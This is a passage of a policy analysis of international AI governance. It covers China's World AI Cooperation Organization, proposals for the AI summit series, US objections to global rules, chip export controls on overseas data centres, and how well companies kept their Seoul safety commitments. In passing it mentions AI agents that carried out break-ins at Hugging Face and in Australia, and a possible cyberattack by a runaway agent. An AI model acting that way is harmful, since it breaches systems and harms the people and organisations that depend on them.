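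It is harder to test whether equal participation makes governments more willing to comply. A government that had no part in drafting a rule can easily tell its public that the rule serves those who wrote it. Chinese leaders often make this argument. Premier Li Qiang warned delegates in Shanghai in July 2025 of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, Xi said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo effort, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China is an unusual advocate for excluded countries, since it has more computing power than any country except the United States.

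Many governments want access to AI most of all. Tanner and colleagues report that at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The World Internet Conference report argues that export controls, which limit access, have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

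The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good precedent for trading access for restraint. It began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. But the substitutes did not threaten the countries that supplied them, whereas Washington believes that advanced chips would strengthen a military rival.

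The same programme's next report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more practical. It uses public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from frontier AI. Most did well on institutions and less well on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

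The report proposes joint work on model evaluation, incident response, agents and open models, capacity-building, and checking whether developers keep their safety commitments. Its executive summary gives the UN no special role in this work, and a dozen willing countries could begin most of it. The report also leaves out military AI and says it does not represent any country's position. It is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, but it shows that Chinese experts can discuss verification in a publication with official connections.

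### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete proposal is for a body outside the UN. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, where China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Fudan University, people from 73 countries and regions attended. Xi promoted the proposal at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

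Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among the founders. Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

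Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Sputnik names them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. Russia's prime minister then signed a resolution accepting it, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The resolution took effect on 26 November, and the Russian site Klerk.ru gives the same date for the agreement itself.

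WAICO was not yet operating in late 2026. It was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. In November the foreign ministry was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

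At a meeting a week after the signing, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, Western experts described WAICO as an exercise in "optics" without clear commitments and said that it had few African participants. The remark about Africa seems inconsistent with the membership. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African states among the 29 founders, and three more signed two weeks later. The speakers may have meant that few African leaders came in person. Their criticism of the commitments is stronger, because published accounts of the agreement describe exchanges of experience and joint projects in research, education and industry, but no limit on what a developer may build.

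The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed in July, but argues that WAICO could still shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. For example, a government that trains its officials on Chinese models and adopts Chinese testing standards may keep buying Chinese systems for years.

Commentators often contrast WAICO with the American-led Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Participants in the same expert meeting worried that the two would make AI governance look like a choice between blocs. But Kazakhstan joined both, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States seems very unlikely to accept, so Beijing risked nothing by inviting it.

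### The case for a small group

Britain acted on the small-group view in 2023, when it chose the guests for the Bletchley Park summit and invited only some of them to the second day. Rishi Sunak argued for including China because it was one of the leading AI powers. This is an argument for choosing countries by capability, which would be unnecessary at a summit open to every country.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, turned the British practice into a general proposal shortly before the Paris summit. Their authors include Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and staff of Google DeepMind, though not all of them agree with every recommendation. The case for a small group rests on four premises:

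1. Only a few states have the developers, experts and regulators that rules for frontier AI would depend on.
2. Small groups reach concrete agreements more easily than large ones.
3. Officials will discuss dangerous capabilities in detail only with people they trust.
4. Other countries can take part in AI governance elsewhere, for instance at the UN.

The first premise is true, but taken literally it supports a much smaller group than the one proposed, because the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of the EU and fifteen countries: the G7 members (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy), China, India, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, Spain and the Netherlands. They justify the longer list with further criteria, such as expert talent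 and experience of regulation. Some members also control something that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The case for giving five EU countries seats alongside the EU seems weaker, because the EU already regulates frontier models on their behalf.

Trust is the premise that bears most directly on safety. Test results that show how a model can help make a weapon are dangerous, and a government that shares them has to rely on the recipient to protect them. Britain's testing plan offered results to countries with "aligned interests" for roughly this reason. But the United States and China are the governments that trust each other least, so a group chosen for trust will tend to leave out one of the two countries whose race it should restrain.

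### How the summits might choose members and keep an agenda

Velasco and colleagues compare four ways of deciding who attends.

| Membership | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The host chooses the guests | Quick decisions and a tailored agenda | Guests change from year to year, and the host may seem to play favourites |
| Countries qualify under fixed criteria | Continuity and a clear path for others to join | A few powers dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree |
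| A permanent core plus the host's guests | Continuity with a variety of views | Tension between the core and the guests |
| Every country may attend | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions, weak texts and a very wide agenda |

They recommend combining fixed criteria with a permanent core, and add several reforms so that work continues from one summit to the next:

- Two tracks would separate the subjects. The core group would deal with frontier AI in Track 1, with leading companies as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of countries would discuss the public benefits of AI.
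- Core countries would bid to host, with the summit rotating between regions where possible. The group would choose each host two years ahead and favour neutral venues, so that rival powers are willing to attend.
- A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate, and a Track 1 committee would keep a plan of work covering several years.
- A small team of staff would stay on from one summit to the next. The writers advise against a full secretariat at this stage, and note that placing one in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, could put off China, which is not a member.
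- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the yearly summits to check progress on earlier promises.
- The series would share information with the UN and with the network of safety institutes.

Ministers promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, but the Paris statement did not mention them. These reforms might have changed that. A Track 1 committee would have kept the subject in its plan, and delegates could have compared drafts at an interim meeting in the autumn of 2024. France would then have found it harder to drop the work quietly.

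The host could still have dropped the subject, because the reforms leave each host with final authority over what its summit produces. The troika might not have helped either, because its members in early 2025 would have been South Korea, France and India, and both France and India wanted a broader agenda. Velasco and colleagues argue that hosts should keep this freedom because leaders put more effort into a summit they can shape. They are probably right, which means that no procedure can fully protect a subject that successive hosts want to avoid.

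The summits have so far followed little of this advice. Attendance grew in Paris and New Delhi, and neither summit had a separate government track for frontier AI that produced its own text. But the hosts for 2027 and 2028 are already known, so planning ahead has become easier.

### Weak texts and missing powers

Critics of universal membership say that consensus among 193 states produces weak texts. At the summits, a small group agreed on the Bletchley testing plan and the largest group endorsed the vague New Delhi declaration, but group size may not explain the difference. The countries behind the testing plan were allies and close partners, and American policy had changed by the time of New Delhi. The US-China talks have only two participants and have not produced a limit on AI development either.

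Defenders of the UN can also reply that the General Assembly does not need consensus. Its resolution on human control of nuclear command systems is more strongly worded than any summit declaration, but the United States and three other nuclear powers voted against it. A majority can adopt strong wording over the objections of the states it is meant to restrain, but it cannot make them comply. If the aim is to slow a race, this is the most serious weakness of the UN-centred case, because the two countries with most of the computing power decide whether a text has any effect, even though small countries have an equal vote on it.

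A small group has more trouble with legitimacy. The proposed core includes no African or Latin American country. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which Britain invited to Bletchley Park, would move to Track 2. Velasco and colleagues answer that these countries already take part in broader institutions and that the core would review its criteria regularly. That answer is incomplete because Track 2 is about the benefits of AI, though a cyberattack by a runaway agent could hit Nairobi as easily as London.

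How much the exclusion matters depends on what the group decides. A small group would have a better claim to legitimacy if its members limited only their own companies, because countries outside would become somewhat safer and lose little. If the members also decided who may buy chips or download models, they would be making rules for others, and the complaint that the group is a rich countries' club would be much stronger.

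A more practical problem is that China is outside both the Bletchley testing plan and the network of safety institutes. The Global Partnership on AI, an older forum that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, also began without China. New countries can join only by consensus among all members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, so a single objection would keep China out. Velasco and colleagues do include China in their core group, and warn that relying too heavily on the safety institutes could discourage it from taking part.

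Members could reduce the problem of trust by choosing subjects that reveal no secrets, such as what counts as a serious incident and which capabilities a developer should test for. Exchanging the results of those tests would reveal a good deal. A core group that included China could start with definitions and methods, while closer allies continued to share results among themselves.

### Whether a UN-centred order would serve China

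Some Western officials suspect that China supports the UN because it expects to win there. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them want technology that China is ready to supply. The rule in China's initiative against "exclusive groups" and technological barriers would also condemn American export controls but require little of Chinese developers.

The suspicion is more convincing for WAICO than for the UN. China proposed WAICO, will host it and keeps its founding treaty, and no G7 country has joined to balance its influence. China says the organisation supports the UN, and Klerk.ru reports that WAICO will use the UN as its central platform. This does not explain why countries need a separate body in Shanghai for capacity-building that UN agencies could organise. A separate body may be faster, since the UN's new AI bodies have no budget of their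 own, or China may prefer a forum where the United States has no vote.

At the UN, China has one vote in the General Assembly and two members on the Scientific Panel, and its 2024 resolution gave the UN only a modest role. China would probably gain more from the United States staying away than it does from UN rules, because other governments would hear fewer alternatives to China's positions. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts agreed that any multilateral forum has better prospects when the United States takes part.

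### Dividing the work

The two positions are partly about different tasks. Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that grouped 47 proposals for international AI institutions by function, including building scientific consensus, setting norms, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits. A body that distributes training and computing power needs to include the countries that lack them, but an emergency line between nuclear powers needs very few members, and more would slow it down.

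Chatham House proposes that smaller coalitions work under the UN's "Dialogue of Dialogues". Some would pool computing power, as Brazil plans to do through 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Others would agree on common standards for narrow problems such as detecting deepfakes. One speaker at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe compared the UN's role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating the players but not writing new music.

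This arrangement suits countries outside the US-China rivalry, which could avoid having to follow several incompatible sets of rules. It does less about the race itself, because the UN cannot make the United States and China accept roles they do not want. For limits on frontier AI, the order used to protect the ozone layer looks more promising. The states that make the dangerous product agree first, then pay or persuade others to join. Developing countries would have good reason to object if the leading states never took the second step.

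### Evidence that would favour each side

So far, no small group that includes China has tried to write specific rules for frontier AI, and every group that did specific work consisted of allies and partners. The case for small groups therefore rests partly on results that may not carry over to a group that includes China. If the 2027 Geneva summit held a session for leading states, and China and the United States agreed there on even one capability threshold, that would strongly support the case for small groups. If China attended but the resulting text was as vague as the Bletchley Declaration, mistrust would look like a bigger obstacle than the number of participants.

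The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a test for the UN because governments must seek "common understandings" there. The case for a UN-centred order would be stronger if the United States and China both accepted a text with precise terms, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. A long text on capacity-building with only general remarks about safety would show that the UN is useful for widening access to AI but not yet for getting countries to accept limits on it.

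It would also help to know whether developers respond to strict national rules by moving their training to countries that have none. If they do, rule-makers will need far more states to take part than the fifteen in the proposed core. If frontier training stays in the United States and China because the chips, power and engineers are there, a small group could achieve a lot before others joined.

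WAICO's first budget and appointments will be better evidence of whether China controls it than the number of signatures. An organisation with several large donors, a director from outside China and published voting rules would be hard to dismiss as an instrument of Beijing. It would deserve more suspicion if China paid for nearly everything and WAICO's technical standards favoured Chinese suppliers.

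## The American case against global rules

The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of worldwide AI rules. Its officials have never set out their whole argument in one document, but their speeches since February 2025 form a fairly coherent case. They object to global rules on four grounds and argue that an American lead in AI would do more for safety.

### Four objections and an alternative

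The first objection is that limits would slow the leader most. If governments capped the computing power used to train one model, American companies would reach the cap first, because the United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers. Chinese companies could keep growing until they caught up. Donald Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said of attempts to control or stifle AI that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", as quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

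The second argument is that rules bind democracies more tightly than their rivals. Employees, the press or a court would be more likely to expose an American company that broke an agreement than a Chinese laboratory that did the same. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a precedent for large-scale cheating by a closed state.

Vice President JD Vance raised the third objection, censorship, in Paris in February 2025, when he said American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. The worry has some basis, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese officials might want a global definition of safe AI to cover political content too.

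The last objection is that international bodies answer to no electorate. If a UN agency regulated badly, American voters could not remove its leaders as they can remove a president. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The alternative to global rules is for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On this view, a country with a lead has time to test its models carefully and can negotiate from a stronger position. Bessent said in May 2026 that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are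 Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

The first objection is the hardest to answer, since a limit that sets the same terms for both countries can still change which of them is ahead. The second is a good argument against rules that nobody can check, but not against rules with inspections. The third, about censorship, is weaker, because a ban on AI that helps build biological weapons need not restrict political speech. The fourth, like the American complaints about the Scientific Panel, is mostly about what UN bodies might become.

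Some American allies draw the opposite conclusion, including Canada, which has no comparable lead to protect. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said the day before Trump's speech that the lack of global governance on AI poses an "enormous risk", AFP reported.

### Why Washington will talk to Beijing

Direct talks with China avoid most of these objections. No third country has a vote, and the United States can leave whenever it likes and can insist that China match any American promise.

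Bessent explained the approach in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the United States should "harbor no illusions" about its differences with China and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes him describing the aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple", which means depending less on China while continuing to trade with it.

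The subjects of the AI talks fit that aim. They include the incident channel and, Lawder reported, a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Neither requires American developers to slow down.

Mint's report, attributed to Fox News, that Trump and Xi both want regulations dates from the day of Trump's APEC speech and is hard to reconcile with it. Trump may have meant that he rejects rules from international bodies but would accept some agreed with Xi, such as the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. However, in Shenzhen Trump rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI as well as "globalist regulation", and the first phrase would cover a bilateral rule too. As Mint relays the Fox remark, Trump did not say which regulations he meant, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

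### What the export controls restrict

While talking to China, the United States also tries to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

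In October 2023 BIS prohibited exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it long left unclear whether this covered renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips therefore rented time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

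#### The rule on overseas data centres

BIS filed a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The announcement by BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It works like this:

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters in China more than a set amount of computing power.
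2. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre later begins to serve such companies on that scale.
3. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies.
4. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before it delivers.

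The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for the figure of 750. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it used 2,048 similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for many business uses, but not enough to train a frontier model. Spreading the work over several sites would not help much, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads.

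The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says it also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. These requirements create some friction with partners. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Singapore and the Emirates were among nine countries that joined the United States in a declaration on secure technology on 15 November, under the Pax Silica alliance. BIS announced the new requirements the same day.

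It is unclear whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside its controls. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which implies that it thought it needed new legislation. It now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The law firms that question this position advise the affected companies, but BIS's earlier guidance is on record.

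The new rule is looser than the Biden administration's last one in at least one respect, because it removes a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That administration issued the control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. Anyone who obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model without repeating the training, so the lead depends on protecting the weights as well as the chips.

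#### Licensed sales and China's objections

The government also permits some sales. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is less advanced than its newest products, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity" of orders because China was developing competing chips, Mint reported. Until that month, Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, which may have reduced their interest in the H200.

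China objects that the controls hinder trade and other countries' development. Xi told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that countries must keep trade and technology open, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). On a call with the US trade representative earlier that month, Chinese negotiators complained about American trade restrictions, according to a Xinhua report cited in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

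Beijing could exploit a further inconsistency, since Washington evidently accepts global rules on AI when it writes them alone. On the day Trump rejected "globalist regulation", an American rule with worldwide reach came into force. Foreign data centres must follow it even though their governments had no part in drafting it.

### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because they measure different things.

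Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was ahead by at least a year, without giving a published measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It combines results from many tests into one index and counts the months until a Chinese model matches an American score. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found a much smaller gap using a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top American model led by 1.7% in February 2025, down from about 9% a year earlier.

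Of these, Epoch's method comes closest to what the administration means by a lead. Votes on chatbot answers measure which model people like to talk to, not which is better at finding flaws in software. But Epoch's figure is almost a year old, and it covers only models that developers have released or allowed others to test, so it misses any that American companies keep to themselves.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is larger than any gap in test scores. This suggests that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, learn from American models after their release, or rent more computing power abroad than national counts include. If renting explains much of the difference, the November rule should widen the test-score gap in 2027.

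### Whether a lead of months buys safety

In principle, a country that is seven months ahead can spend three months on tests and safeguards and still lead by four. Seven months is also a large difference in capability. At the doubling rate the Scientific Panel estimates, American agents can handle tasks two to more than three times as long as Chinese agents can.

The American lead clearly helps defence because it gives American companies time to use their own models to find and repair flaws in hospital networks and power grids. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so once they match an American capability, anyone can download it, including criminals.

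But the time gained from a seven-month lead over China helps only if American companies use it, and Trump has asked them not to slow down. They also compete with one another, so a company that stopped for three months could lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Congress could solve this by requiring every developer to carry out the same tests. The argument for a lead therefore also supports national regulation, which an administration opposed only to global rules could accept.

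A lead in AI also does not protect a country from its own models. The agents behind the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins ran on American models. The leading country meets new failures first, so it has no one else's experience to learn from.

### Whether controls and talks undermine each other

The export controls have not stopped the talks so far. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump and Xi met on the day the data centre rule took effect, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Bessent is responsible for much of both policies, since he leads the talks for the United States and his department helped to write the rule.

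The controls may still limit what the talks can achieve. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, said progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls. If Chinese officials believe Washington wants to keep their country behind permanently, they will probably see an American safety proposal as another way of doing so. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous models. But Bessent has said he expects no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, so Beijing has little reason to think restraint would get it more chips.

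Others fear the reverse, that Washington will loosen export controls on chips to keep the talks going. There is little evidence of this yet. Trump approved the H200 sales five months before the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI, and the largest change to the controls since then tightened them.

### American critics on both sides

Some American politicians want far more restraint than the administration does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. Her proposal does not depend on China's agreement. The administration would object that pausing alone gives up the lead, an objection Ansari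 does not address in her post.

A more moderate criticism is that the United States loses influence by staying out of multilateral forums. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account agreed that these forums would also work better with the United States taking part. The administration could attend, oppose a global regulator and still help write definitions and testing methods that suit American companies.

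Critics on the other side think Washington already gives away too much. John Moolenaar, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, objected to the H200 sales in December 2025 because the chips were far better than anything China could make. People who share his view see similar risks in the talks. Exchanging testing methods could teach Chinese developers how American companies find and fix weaknesses, and friendly summits could make Washington reluctant to enforce its own controls. The first risk depends on what the two sides share, since a list of dangers to test for reveals much less than the test results. The second is harder to judge from outside because governments rarely announce a decision not to enforce a rule.

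### The Biden administration in the same forums

Joe Biden's administration also wanted to stay ahead of China, and it introduced the chip controls in 2022. But it used the summits, the General Assembly and the network of safety institutes to spread American ideas about safety. It also promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed, though China did not.

That approach produced cooperation on testing among allies and one specific statement with China, on nuclear weapons. The statement came from direct talks, not from an AI summit or the UN. China did not accept a limit on AI development. Trump's officials can therefore argue that they gave up little by withdrawing from multilateral work. The withdrawal may hurt the United States most in May 2027, if American diplomats stay away from the second Global Dialogue and other countries settle the wording without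 them.

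## Whether pledges made at these forums change behaviour

The Trump administration lost little by withdrawing from work at the summits and the UN unless the pledges made there gradually change what companies and governments do. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul are the best test, because they contain specific promises and twenty developers have signed them.

### What defenders and critics expect

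Defenders of voluntary declarations think they change behaviour slowly, without forcing anyone to act. A company that promises a safety framework has to employ people to write one, and those people then argue for safety inside the company. A government that promises to test models needs an institute to do it. Once enough companies and countries describe the risks in the same terms, lawmakers can use those terms to write rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) applied this argument to China and the West, suggesting that the growing consensus on safety could provide an informal route to international rules.

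Critics reply that companies promise what they would do anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The Seoul text gives this criticism some support. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), it drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit, OpenAI five months before and Google DeepMind only days before, so signing required little that was new from these three companies.

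If the critics are right, signatories should behave much like similar companies that did not sign, and they should drop a promise when it starts to conflict with their interests. If the defenders are right, companies that had no framework should have written one because of the Seoul summit, and the practice should continue after the summit.

### How companies scored

The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by the end of 2025. It names six that had not: the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI; Mistral in France; Inflection in the United States; and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung, which also signed, appear on neither list.

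A campaign group called the Midas Project applied a stricter test in February 2025 by checking every component of the pledge. It found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding, so 34% is not a failing grade. A better benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies therefore promise far less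 than their competitors have already shown to be possible.

These scores measure what companies promise, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers what they do. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey. The institute is a campaign group and chose the experts, which is a reason for some caution about the grades.

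The table combines the two studies and lists American companies first. It counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as American because Google owns it. A dash means the researchers did not score the company. The framework entries for MiniMax and 01.AI date from late 2025.

| Company | Country | Signed the Seoul text | Published a framework | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall score, where an A is 4.0 (Future of Life Institute) |
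|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Yes | Yes | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | Yes | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | United States | Yes | Yes | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | United States | Yes | Yes | 16% | D | 0.65 |
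| NVIDIA | United States | Yes | Yes | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | United States | Yes | Yes | 11% | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Yes | No | – | D- | 0.88 |
| MiniMax | China | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| 01.AI | China | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | – | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | – | F | 0.47 |

Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind in one study and well below it in the other, because the first covers only the text of the frameworks.

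xAI is an example of how far text and conduct can diverge. Its framework promises to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month later, left the thresholds out.

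Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute also graded in the previous edition of its index, only Meta received a higher grade this time, while the grades of Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The index prints both a C and a C+ for OpenAI's score of 2.28, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's grade fell too. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline.

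Wang and colleagues studied an older set of promises, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. No Chinese company took part. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Some may protect their weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons, but then outsiders cannot tell whether they kept the promise.

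### Chinese companies and their domestic pledges

Zhipu signed the Seoul text and Alibaba did not, but neither has published a framework, and their overall scores are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.87. Two companies are too few to show whether signing changes behaviour, but the critics would predict this result.

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed one as published and partly implemented, but the institute's 2026 edition lists none. Stelling and colleagues also found none, so the 2025 entry was probably a mistake or relied on the company's own account.

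We can also infer less from a Chinese company's lack of a framework than from an American company's. Since 2023 China has required developers of many public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies often treat even voluntary standards as requirements in practice, and so have less need to make their own promises. But the official assessments deal mainly with content, discrimination and ordinary security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) says they leave a gap on catastrophic risks.

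Chinese companies have made domestic pledges that fill part of this gap. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A new version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, these commitments include no threshold at which a company must stop.

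AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Others argue that its absence means little. They say the second text was a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the first.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a Seoul framework is the one released in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It defines "yellow lines", at which a developer adds safeguards, and "red lines", at which the developer may have to restrict development or release. The two organisations offer it as a model for other developers, and no company has to use it.

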